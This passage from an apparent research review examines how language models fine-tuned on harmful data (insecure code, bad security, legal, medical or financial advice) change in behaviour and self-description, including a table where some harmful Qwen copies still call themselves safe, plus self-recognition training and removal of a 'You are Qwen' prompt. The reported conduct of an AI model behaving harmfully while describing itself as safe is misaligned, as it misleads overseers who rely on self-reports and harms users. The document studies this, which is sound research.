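Even a fresh copy of the model that wrote a description matched the original choices less closely after reading it (0.918) than with no description (0.979). Unrelated prose of the same nominal length shifted its choices only slightly less on average, so much of this shift may come from having any extra text in the prompt.

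Models failed to pass on the character that training had given them, but they could pass on one they had just read about. Babu and colleagues gave some models a policy of about 150 words on what to prefer and had them describe themselves while following it. Those descriptions produced a gain of 0.185 in other models, almost as much as the policy itself (0.198). The comparison with the trained character isn't quite fair, because the models that wrote these descriptions had the policy in front of them and the models that received the descriptions had more room to improve.

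X's German lies between these cases because it is a stated fact, like the policy, but one the model learned during training and has to retrieve.

### Harmful models that describe themselves as safe

Models that have acquired a bad character through training offer a sharper test, because their conduct has changed so much that an accurate self-description would have to change too. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reported that the self-descriptions of such models change with their conduct. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, report that whether this happens depends on what the model was trained on.

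Six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B were fine-tuned, each on harmful examples from one field. Each copy then answered 350 questions on sensitive subjects ten times, and another model scored the answers for harm. In a separate test, the copies read 150 pairs of descriptions, one of a safe AI and one of a harmful AI, and chose the AI they resembled more.

| Harmful training data | Chose the harmful AI's description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
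|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical and extreme sports advice | 96% to 100% | 87% to 93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The last column counts a question if even one of ten answers was harmful, so it overstates how often the models would answer harmfully in a single conversation. The middle column still shows a stark contrast. The copy trained on security advice was as harmful as any other, but it always chose the description of the safe AI. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern slightly less clearly.

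The forced choice misses shifts in self-assessment that are too small to change the answer. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the three copies that chose the safe description rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, while the original Qwen rated itself 0.04.

Weckauff and colleagues also showed each copy one of its own answers next to an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The insecure-code copy picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful. This is limited evidence of self-recognition because every pair contained one harmless and one harmful answer. A model that always picked the harmless answer would get nearly the same scores without recognizing its own answers.

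A preliminary analysis of the activations suggests why harmful behavior and self-assessment can change separately. In every copy, the direction that tracked harmful behavior was nearly perpendicular to the one that tracked self-assessment, so a model's activations could shift along one with little change along the other.

None of this involved a name, and it went from conduct to description, the opposite direction from the German example. But it does limit what researchers can learn by asking a model. A model trained on documents about X might even reply in German and deny it, so researchers have to look at its actual replies.

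### Training a model to recognize itself

Changing how a model describes itself or how it behaves sometimes changes the other too. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports several such cases, although the two need not change together if they can differ. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-32B and ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B on harmful data such as bad medical advice, or on unpopular tastes in art. Training on such tastes also makes models malicious.

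Each model first answered the question "Who are you?" 100 times. The original models gave one or two distinct answers. After the harmful training, most gave many different answers and often left out the correct name or developer. Their accuracy at recognizing their own writing also fell to about chance in nearly every case.

Tagade and colleagues then tried to reverse the misalignment. They showed a model 2,000 pairs of news summaries, one its own and one by an older Claude model, and trained it to identify its own. In GPT-4.1 trained on unpopular tastes, this reduced average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08. Training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge reduced it to the same range, so the reversal doesn't depend on the model's sense of itself. In Qwen, self-recognition training was the least effective of the four.

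Self-recognition training worked better when it came before the harmful training. In GPT-4.1, it was the only extra training that lowered all four measures of misalignment, while the others improved some measures and worsened others. In Qwen, training on correct financial advice first left the model more vulnerable to risky financial advice than no preparation did. Self-recognition training was not always the best choice, but it never made results substantially worse.

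Tagade and colleagues also tried the reverse treatment, using the same pairs of summaries but assigning the answers at random, so that the model learned nothing reliable about which text was its own. Qwen and Seed became more misaligned, whether this training came before or after the harmful data. The versions of GPT-4.1 trained this way failed OpenAI's safety checks. The obvious explanation is that a confused identity weakens good conduct, but training a model on random answers might also do harm whatever the question is. Repeating the treatment with a question unrelated to authorship would test this.

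Tagade and colleagues trained a clean copy of GPT-4.1 on statements that a harmful version had made about itself. The copy became slightly more misaligned overall than the harmful version, mostly in scenarios where it acted as an agent. Training on statements by the original GPT-4.1 had no such effect. The copy may have become what the statements described, but Tagade and colleagues acknowledge that models can also pick up traits from another model's output when the text never mentions them.

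Blandfort and Pawar found a related effect when they trained models on records of the models' own behavior to make their self-predictions more accurate. The predictions improved, but the behavior also changed, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before the training.

### Removing "You are Qwen"

Only one of these interventions involved a name. Qwen2.5 adds a default system prompt beginning "You are Qwen" whenever the training data contain no system prompt. Tagade and colleagues removed this prompt during the harmful training and kept everything else the same. Misalignment fell for all three datasets, and by more than half for risky financial advice.

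They infer that the harmful training has more effect when the model has a well-defined character to change. On this view, a model trained with "You are Qwen" in its prompt learns something about Qwen, while a model trained without it has a less definite character to learn about. If so, the result is good evidence that a name in the prompt can carry a trained character from one situation to another. However, if the tests used the default prompt, the models trained without it faced an unfamiliar prompt, and habits learned under one prompt often weaken under another. Repeating the comparison with a meaningless sentence in place of "You are Qwen", removed in the same way, would show how much of the effect is due to the name.

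Either way, the name came from the prompt, as it did in the renaming test and for GPT-4o.

### A character without its name

The two studies of harmful training had similar results for insecure code. After training on it, Weckauff and colleagues' Qwen still chose the safe AI's description, and Tagade and colleagues' GPT-4.1 still identified itself correctly. In GPT-4.1, the interventions based on self-recognition and self-description also worked less well after training on insecure code than after training on unpopular tastes. This would be expected if the insecure code changed the model's behavior but left its self-description mostly unchanged.

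The two groups seem to disagree about financial and medical advice. Tagade and colleagues find a model with a fragmented identity, while Weckauff and colleagues find one that describes itself as harmful almost every time. Part of the difference comes from the questions, because "Who are you?" allows many more answers than a choice between two descriptions.

Both findings could also be true of the same model. Qwen might become inconsistent about its name and developer but still have a stable view of what kind of AI it is. Nobody seems to have tested both in one set of fine-tuned models, which would be easy to do. If the two can separate in this way, a model trained as X could stop calling itself X and keep answering in German, because the habit had become tied to the character and no longer depended on the name.
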